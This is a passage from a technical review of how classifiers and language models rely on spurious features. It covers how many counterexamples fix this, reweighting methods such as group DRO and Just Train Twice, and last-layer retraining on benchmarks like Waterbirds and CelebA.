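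| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it like "Sue is eager to sleep" and unlike "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Does the main verb end in "-ing"? |

Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 tasks. In one of them, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither. The linguistic feature is the core feature, and the surface feature is the spurious one.

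Each test sentence has exactly one of the two features, so the two rules give opposite answers. The test sentences also come from different templates. The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature on these sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. If the model makes equally many mistakes on both labels, the score equals 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy, so a score of 0.8 means 90% accuracy.

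Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on every task, replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
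|---|---|
| 1 million | Shift still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Shift already under way at 0% |

These results pool all 20 tasks, which differ a good deal. When the core feature was an irregular past verb and the spurious feature was title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The 1-million-word model eventually stopped relying on title case but never learned to use the verbs. Sentence length was such a weak spurious feature that most models followed the linguistic rule without any counterexamples.

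The weaker models could usually detect the linguistic features. In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most models scored close to the maximum, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on syntactic category and syntactic construction. Warstadt and colleagues excluded from the pooled results any model that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control task. A model that followed title case could therefore recognize irregular verbs but did not use them when an easier rule fitted the data. Further pretraining helped mostly by strengthening the model's preference for features it could already detect.

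The models also differed in ways other than the amount of text. All of them were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, but RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages. The researchers also considered smaller networks for the smaller text collections.

Later results suggest that a network's design matters too. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, included MSGS tasks without counterexamples. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most scores were negative, but the entry ELC-BERT sometimes did better than Llama 2, a much larger model. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports that increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised the average MSGS score, multiplied by 100, from 29.4 to 47.2 for ELC-BERT and from −9.7 to 27.7 for another entry, BootBERT.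 With 100 million words, the leading entries scored between 27.7 and 58.0, so the choice of model mattered about as much as ten times more text.

### When the core feature is harder to learn

MSGS shows that the number of counterexamples a classifier needs depends on the spurious feature and on pretraining. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, kept both fixed and varied the core feature. They trained a small network from random weights to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The core feature ranged from very easy (the sequence contains a 1) to hard (two neighbouring numbers are equal).

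The initial training set had 100,000 sequences with both features, labeled 1, and 100,000 with neither, labeled 0. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds. A spurious-only counterexample contains a 2 but lacks the core feature, so it is labeled 0. A core-only counterexample has the core feature but no 2, so it is labeled 1.

With the easiest core feature, the network learned the right rule even when there were only 10 spurious-only counterexamples against 100,000 sequences with both features. With the hardest, 100,000 against 100,000 was usually not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2 but still made little use of the equal neighbours. These are averages over runs with different numbers of core-only counterexamples, so they do not mean that 10 counterexamples would be enough on their own. Still, with the same network, spurious feature and initial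 amount of data, the number of spurious-only counterexamples needed went from about 10 to more than the experiment included.

The network was able to learn the hard feature. When Jha and colleagues trained it to detect each core feature directly, using balanced data, its error was below 7.5% in every case. As in MSGS, a network that can detect a feature won't necessarily use it when an easier one is available.

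The type of counterexample also mattered. With the hardest core feature and at most 10 core-only counterexamples, no number of spurious-only ones improved accuracy on new core-only sequences. This is a practical problem because researchers usually add the spurious-only kind. It is easy to write sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, as Min and colleagues did, but much harder to write entailed pairs with no words in common. The counterexamples in MSGS include both kinds, which may be one reason so few were enough.

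Adding too few counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy on some sequences. As the number of core-only counterexamples rose to about 2,000 (1% of the initial data), accuracy improved on sequences with the core feature but stayed level or fell on those without it. Jha and colleagues think the network had moved from the rule "no 2 means label 0" to "no 2 means label 1", which is just as shallow. Accuracy rose on all types of sequence together only when more counterexamples were added. A test containing only examples like those added would have missed the early losses.

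### Do easily learned shortcuts need fewer counterexamples?

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 5,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text in a passage, and on 4,000 from RACE, where each question has four answer options. For each shortcut, they looked for the share at which the model scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails.

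| Dataset | Shortcut | Share of counterexamples at which scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Look in the first sentence | 70% |
| SQuAD | Look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question | No clear point; shortcut questions score higher at almost every share |
| SQuAD | Choose the only name, date or other entity of the right type | No clear point; shortcut questions score higher at almost every share |
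| RACE | Use the presence of one telltale word in an answer option | 80% |
| RACE | Choose the option with the most words in common with the passage and question | 90% |

To find out which shortcuts are easiest to learn, Shinoda and colleagues trained models on questions from each dataset where all of its shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions where only one did. The easiest to learn was the first-sentence shortcut on SQuAD and the telltale word on RACE. They concluded that easily learned shortcuts need a smaller share of counterexamples.

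This seems to contradict other work. In Fazla and Hashemi's theory, the stronger a spurious feature is, the more common counterexamples must be before it loses its early advantage. Shinoda and colleagues themselves cite experiments by Lovering and colleagues in which cues that were easier to extract required more counterexamples.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different measures. Lovering and colleagues asked how many counterexamples it takes to make the error on counterexamples low, while Shinoda and colleagues asked when two scores become equal. Those scores could be equal when both are low. A gap between them also need not indicate a shortcut, because some questions are easier for any reader. A question that asks "when" is easier if the passage contains one date than if it contains five, even for someone who reads the whole passage. A model could therefore do better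 on such questions whatever the share of counterexamples, without relying on the shortcut.

The first-sentence shortcut seems to have no such built-in advantage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 88.7% when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6% when it was elsewhere. In that training set, 68% of the answers are outside the first sentence, close to the 70% at which Shinoda and colleagues found equal scores.

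A shortcut can still help predict the answer when half of the examples contradict it, so a share of 70% is less extreme than it looks next to the 0.1% in MSGS. In a task with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a shortcut that picks one option carries no information when 75% of the questions contradict it. The RACE results of 80% and 90% are not far above that. Likewise, if half of all answers were in the first sentence of passages with five or six sentences, position would still be a strong clue.

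A model that learns a cue easily can also use it in reverse. When more than 70% of the SQuAD training questions had answers outside the first sentence, accuracy on first-sentence questions fell, probably because the model had begun to avoid that sentence. Accuracy on first-sentence questions and accuracy on the others therefore become equal near the point where position stops being useful. A cue that the model hardly learns affects both scores less, so they still differ if one type of question is harder. This would produce the pattern that Shinoda and colleagues found, even if the easily learned shortcut reduced accuracy far more when counterexamples were rare.

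Ko and colleagues also trained BERT on only the 28,263 questions whose answers are in the first sentence, so the training data had no counterexamples. F1 was 85.8% on first-sentence questions and 12.1% on the rest. After training on a random sample of the same size, F1 on the whole test set was 85.1%. Including some counterexamples therefore matters a great deal for the position shortcut, even though its two scores become equal at a smaller share of counterexamples than those for other shortcuts. The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. The evidence for Shinoda and colleagues' ordering is also thin, with only three crossing points across two datasets.

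Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, made the two types of question easier to compare by writing each in two versions. One version could be answered only by recognizing a paraphrase. For the other, they deleted any sentences from the passage that offered a competing answer of the right type, which might leave only one person as a possible answer to a question starting with "who".

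BiDAF, a question-answering network older than BERT, scored an F1 of 69% on the harder versions after training on those alone. When shortcut versions made up 90% of the training data, F1 fell to 55%. The training set stayed at 6,306 questions, so the number of harder ones fell to about 630, and part of the drop in F1 could come from having fewer examples of paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues also found that BERT and BiDAF still did better on the shortcut versions after training on an even mix. They attribute this to the shortcut being easier to learn, and show that BERT needed 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90% on the shortcut versions and 350 on the harder ones. But deleting the competing answers also makes a question easier for a careful reader, so a gap between the versions doesn't prove that the models rely on the shortcut.

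### Does the dose keep falling in larger models?

RoBERTa-base needed fewer counterexamples than models with less pretraining, but experiments on larger models have not shown that this trend continues. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, questions about documents, and instructions such as a word limit. A spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer, appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

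Accuracy often fell at the higher share, but on some arithmetic tasks it stayed the same or rose slightly. Larger models may have been more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The two shares were too far apart to locate a threshold. They also measure how many examples follow the pattern, so they are more like the frequency of the actors' names in the film reviews than a share of counterexamples.

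*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives a reason to distrust average curves. It trained small language models to turn statements into questions, a task for which they could learn either of two rules. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the grammatical rule moves "will" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The researchers varied the share of training sentences that encourage the grammatical rule and trained 80 models at each share, changing only the random seed.

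Average accuracy rose sharply at 10%, but the models had split into two groups, one for each rule. At 90%, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while most models with six layers reached 100% and some scored 0%. Deeper networks were therefore more likely both to learn the grammatical rule perfectly and to miss it completely. These sentences are weaker evidence than true counterexamples, since models were still divided when all the data favored the grammatical rule.

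Large models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labeled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table shows how often the models followed that rule on test examples where the two rules gave different labels.

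| Model | Intended rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (no instruction training) | The dataset's usual label | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Text-davinci-002 (trained to follow instructions) | The dataset's usual label | 59.1% | 68.5% |
| Davinci | Another feature, such as topic or length | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Text-davinci-002 | Another feature, such as topic or length | 30.5% | 51.6% |

Even when half the examples favoured the intended rule, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative features only about half the time. That 50% share is 500 times the share that was enough for RoBERTa-base on irregular verbs, but the numbers of counterexamples are similar (8 and 10). Fine-tuning also changed RoBERTa's weights over five passes through the data, whereas text-davinci-002 only received its examples in a prompt. The share measured with one method of learning is therefore a poor guide to the share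 required with another.

The effect also depended on the rule. With the same eight examples, text-davinci-002 became 45.9 points more likely to classify MNLI pairs by whether the text came from a government document or a telephone call. The gain was 12.7 points for word overlap and only 0.7 for negation. Si and colleagues found that changes to the prompt generally worked less well when the model already strongly preferred the other rule.

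A model may even ignore the examples in its prompt. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2024) trained transformers on sequences of labeled Waterbirds images, 10% of them counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 images as with two, because the transformers had stored the task in their weights. They began to use the examples once the researchers shuffled the numbers representing each image, using a different order for each sequence.

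Describing the intended rule can work better than adding counterexamples. When Si and colleagues wanted text-davinci-002 to use an alternative feature, an instruction raised the feature's use by 24.2 points and a short explanation after each example raised it by 33.8, compared with 21.1 for the eight disambiguating examples. The same kind of instruction lowered the feature's use by 2.4 points in davinci, which had no instruction training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning by adding a written description of the task as a second training signal when the examples fit more than one rule.

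## Can giving more weight to rare examples replace collecting more of them?

Counterexamples can be hard to collect, particularly in fields such as medicine. Several methods instead make the rare examples in the existing dataset count for more during training. Most of these methods require group labels, which record each example's class and spurious feature (such as "waterbird, land background").

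### Balancing the groups

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies each example's loss by 1/p̂_g, where p̂_g is the share of training examples in that example's group g. Training then minimizes (1/n) Σ (1/p̂_g) ℓ(θ; x, y). A group with n_g of the n examples has p̂_g = n_g/n, so its weights add up to n_g × n/n_g = n, which is the same total for every group.

Drawing training images so that each group is equally likely to come up can have a similar effect. The last column below shows the average number of times each image would appear in 4,795 such draws, or one pass through Waterbirds.

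| Group | Images | Weight, 1/p̂_g | Weight relative to a landbird on land | Appearances per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 | 19 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 | 62 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Together, the two minority groups make up half of the total weight instead of 5%. In the two-weight model of slow correction, this is equivalent to p = 50%, which removes the delay. But real networks can also memorize individual examples.

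Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. It keeps every example in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the other groups, and the model is then trained as usual. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Groups with equal weight can still end up with unequal accuracy, because some are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, the objective is

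min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

An equivalent form uses group weights q_g that are never negative and add up to 1:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The two are equivalent because the largest possible weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group. Moving all the weight at once can make training unstable, so the algorithm adjusts it gradually and alternates between updating the weights and updating the network:

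1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose η_q is 0.01, one group has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 0.1. Before the division in step 3, each update raises the first group's weight by 2% and the second's by 0.1%. After 100 updates to each group at those losses, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's is 6.7 times what it was at the start. Once the network improves on the first group, that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing faster than the second's.

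Fixed weights can't always match group DRO. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Fixed weights fail there because fitting one point well and the other badly gives a lower weighted sum of losses than a compromise does.

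Small groups also tend to have higher loss on new data than on training data. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In networks with a strong penalty on large weights, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

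### Guessing which examples are rare

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that does not need group labels for the training data. It has two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes, T, and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set E.
2. Train a second network on all the data, multiplying the loss of every example in E by a constant λ_up.

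The method relies on the first network learning the spurious feature before it fits the exceptions. If the first stage runs for too long, the network memorizes the counterexamples and they drop out of the error set. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked better than stopping earlier or later.

The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but counterexamples made up only about 45% of the set. Slightly more than half of the images were waterbirds on water, which fit the background rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between classes. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since replacing each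 one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### How the methods compare

Researchers usually compare these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MultiNLI in which the spurious feature is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Pairs with these words are usually labeled as contradictions. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

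The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for ERM and Just Train Twice come from Liu and colleagues, those for inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for subsampling from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). All the methods used group labels in the validation set, a separate set of examples used to choose settings such as the learning rate.

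| Method | Group labels in training data? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Yes | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Kirichenko and colleagues reached 91.9% with ordinary training on the version of Waterbirds with 50% counterexamples. Group DRO comes within a percentage point of that result using the original 240 counterexamples, so on this dataset, with a pretrained network, weighting works almost as well as removing the correlation from the data.

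The gaps between methods are smaller when every method receives the same amount of tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs per combination, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% |
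| Inverse-frequency sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

Well-tuned ERM did about as well as Just Train Twice, so much of that method's apparent advantage seems to come from tuning. Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues think this is because the spurious correlation there is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Full balancing therefore fixes only a minor problem, and subsampling discards all but 9,126 pairs to do it. Group DRO can instead adjust the weights only as much as the group losses require.

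### Why weights stop working in large networks

A weight multiplies an example's loss, so it has little effect once that loss is close to zero. In a large network that has memorized the counterexamples, even a weight of 62 hardly changes the gradient.

In logistic regression, weighted and ordinary training approach the same classifier over a long training run if the model can classify all its training data correctly and has no penalty on large parameters. Let m be an example's margin, which is its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). When m is large, the logistic loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying this by 62 gives 62e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 4.1)), because the natural logarithm of 62 is about 4.1, so the weight has the same effect as subtracting 4.1 from the margin. The margins keep growing during training, so this fixed difference matters less and less. With or without the weights 1/p̂_g,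 the decision boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which keeps the nearest training points as far away as possible and doesn't depend on those weights.

Sagawa and colleagues found much the same in real networks. They first trained ResNet-50 with standard settings until it fitted nearly all the training data. They then tried to prevent such a close fit, either by penalizing squared weights much more strongly (10,000 times the usual penalty on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

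| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, although it helped on Waterbirds. A strong penalty or early stopping made ERM worse and group DRO much better. A network that can't fit all its training data has to give up accuracy on some examples, and the weight given to each group determines which ones. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On MultiNLI with early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ERM, but a stronger penalty did not help.

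### Why discarding data can work better

Subsampling depends much less on these precautions. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for inverse-frequency sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. Weighting leaves those points in place, but subsampling removes many of them, which moves the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) includes a proof that balancing groups by subsampling lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

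A related reason, from the memorization account, is that subsampling removes most of the points that a network relying on a noisy core feature would have to memorize. In their study of network size, Sagawa and colleagues compared a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA with a small one trained on the full dataset using inverse-frequency weights. The large network had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the small one. On Waterbirds, a large model trained on 4.6% of the data did at least as well as the best small model trained on all of it. Increasing model size improved worst-group performance with subsampling but not with weighting.

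Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping can make weighting resemble subsampling. Their best inverse-frequency run on Waterbirds lasted three passes. If each pass drew 4,795 images, the network would have trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but on only about 64% of the images of landbirds on land at least once.

Larger datasets with the same share of counterexamples usually give higher accuracy, so these results don't mean that small datasets are better. Subsampling works here because the pretrained networks need few examples to learn the task. Networks that start from random weights may need more.

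### Tuning without group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose T, λ_up and the other settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results were worse than those of ERM tuned with group labels.

All the methods in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison did worse when tuned without group labels. Worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by an average of 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO, 15.6 for ordinary training (ERM) and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. This left Just Train Twice, which was designed to avoid group labels, at about 54%, below ERM's 58%.

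A few labels can be enough, however. Just Train Twice kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 labeled images, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that number. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a small labeled set to guide the weights themselves. Their method estimates how changing each unlabeled example's weight would affect the loss of each labeled group, then adjusts the weights to help the worst-performing group. They report an average gain of 1 point over the best earlier method that needed the same number of group labels.

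### When the minority group itself changes

Weighting also relies on the rare examples in the training set resembling those the network is given later. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested cases where they do not. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set.

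On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 91.0% to 56.3% for progressive data expansion, which starts with a balanced subset and adds the remaining data in stages. It fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%, for a method proposed by Jo and colleagues that also trains on altered versions of each image's internal representation. The method shifts each representation slightly in the direction that increases the loss, with larger shifts for smaller groups. Some of these drops in accuracy may occur because glasses make hair colour or faces harder to recognize, whatever the training data.

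The change of species on Waterbirds had a much smaller effect, lowering group DRO's accuracy by 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The 94.1% is its accuracy on the original task with corrected labels, because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the uncorrected labels, its accuracy on that task was 90.6%, which made the change of species seem to improve it.

### Groups with few or no members

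In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender also compared correction methods on their small datasets. In datasets where both classes had a minority group, each of these groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes tuning unreliable. If one network classifies 60% of a group correctly and another 80%, and their errors are independent, the worse network will score at least as well on two images 54% of the time.

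Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. An automatic tool for finding the groups had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct class has really changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the teacher provides new information about every altered image. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that already relied on the spurious feature, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training.

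Giving rare images more weight increases their influence on training but adds no new images. When there are only a few, a high weight also makes a large network more likely to memorize them. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new images instead. Its method sorts the training images into clusters, adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to them, and produces more images for the rarer clusters. Combined with last-layer retraining on generated images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, without group labels. Some of the added variety comes from the photographs on which Stable Diffusion was originally trained.

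Weighting cannot help if a group has no examples. The group's inverse frequency is undefined, group DRO has no loss to compute for it, and subsampling every group to its size would leave no data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation can still work, because it creates the missing examples. In the original CoinRun training, the empty group was the disambiguating levels, so no weighting of the levels it did contain would have favoured going for the coin.

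## Can retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set repair the model?

In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers z₁, …, z_d, called features, and the last layer combines them linearly into a score, w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b. With two classes, the sign of the score decides the label. A network that misclassifies a puffin in a forest may lack features that describe the bird well, or it may have them but give more weight to features that describe the background. In the second case, new weights for the last layer would be enough to fix the problem, and fitting them takes far fewer images than training a whole network.

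### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues believe the second case is common, and their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer:

1. Train a network on the full training set by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Run a separate set of images with group labels through the frozen layers and record the features.
3. Balance the groups by subsampling these images.
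4. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty proportional to Σ|w_j|, the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, the separate images come from the validation set. Its smallest groups have 133 images each, so the balanced set has 532. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, almost four for every image, so the last layer could easily overfit. The penalty reduces this risk by setting many weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 88.6%.

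The table also includes CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
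| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the spurious feature helps on most images. The method also works on networks that start out much worse. It raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tried using only training images for both stages. When they reused images that the network had already trained on, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. When they kept the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only for retraining, it was 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA.

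On CelebA, images of blond men were more useful for retraining the last layer when the network had not already trained on them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's features for minority images it has trained on differ from its features for new images of the same kind, as would happen if the network had memorized the training images. Last-layer weights fitted to the old images therefore work less well on the new ones.

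### Evidence that the network had already learned the core feature

If a network has learned to recognize birds, it should do well once the misleading backgrounds are gone. Kirichenko and colleagues' network trained on the usual Waterbirds mix had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with 50% counterexamples reached 94.7%, and one trained with none reached 94.0%, although it scored only 38.4% on normal images. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%. In the reversed task, where the background is the label, networks trained with each of the three shares of counterexamples scored between 92.7% and 93.6% when the birds were removed.

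A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background therefore shifts the total in the wrong direction without changing the bird's contribution.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), compares ordinary training with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. Retraining the last layer of each model changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. On all six datasets, once the last layer was retrained, methods designed to protect minority groups beat ordinary training by at most 1 to 2 points. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore seems to come from better weights in the last layer, not from better features.

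Removing the spurious feature is not always a reliable way to test whether a network has learned the core feature. In Dominoes, where the top half of each image is a 0 or a 1, a network may treat a blank top half as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted a logistic regression to the network's features, using balanced data, and measured how accurately it decoded the core feature. When the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, decoding accuracy reached 99%, even though the network had trained without counterexamples and scored 0% on the worst group.

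Some of that accuracy might come from features learned for the 0s and 1s, so the researchers also decoded from a network trained only on the top halves. Its accuracy was 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Without counterexamples, the main network clearly beat this control only on the 7s and 9s. With 1% or 5% counterexamples, it beat the control on all three versions and nearly matched a network trained on the core feature alone. A small share of counterexamples thus appears able to improve the features even when the last layer still relies on the digit.

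The five-colour version of Colored MNIST shows how retraining changes the dose-response curve. The figures are for worst-group accuracy.

| Share of counterexamples in first-stage training | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |

Retraining makes the curve much flatter, but it also adds a lot of counterexamples. The validation set is a tenth of MNIST with randomly assigned colours, so about 4,800 of its 6,000 images are counterexamples. The training set with 0.5% counterexamples has only about 270.

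### How much comes from pretraining?

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of birds. They may have known how to recognize birds before they saw any of the Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two kinds of training:

| Source of the features | Waterbirds before | Waterbirds after | CelebA before | CelebA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
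| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
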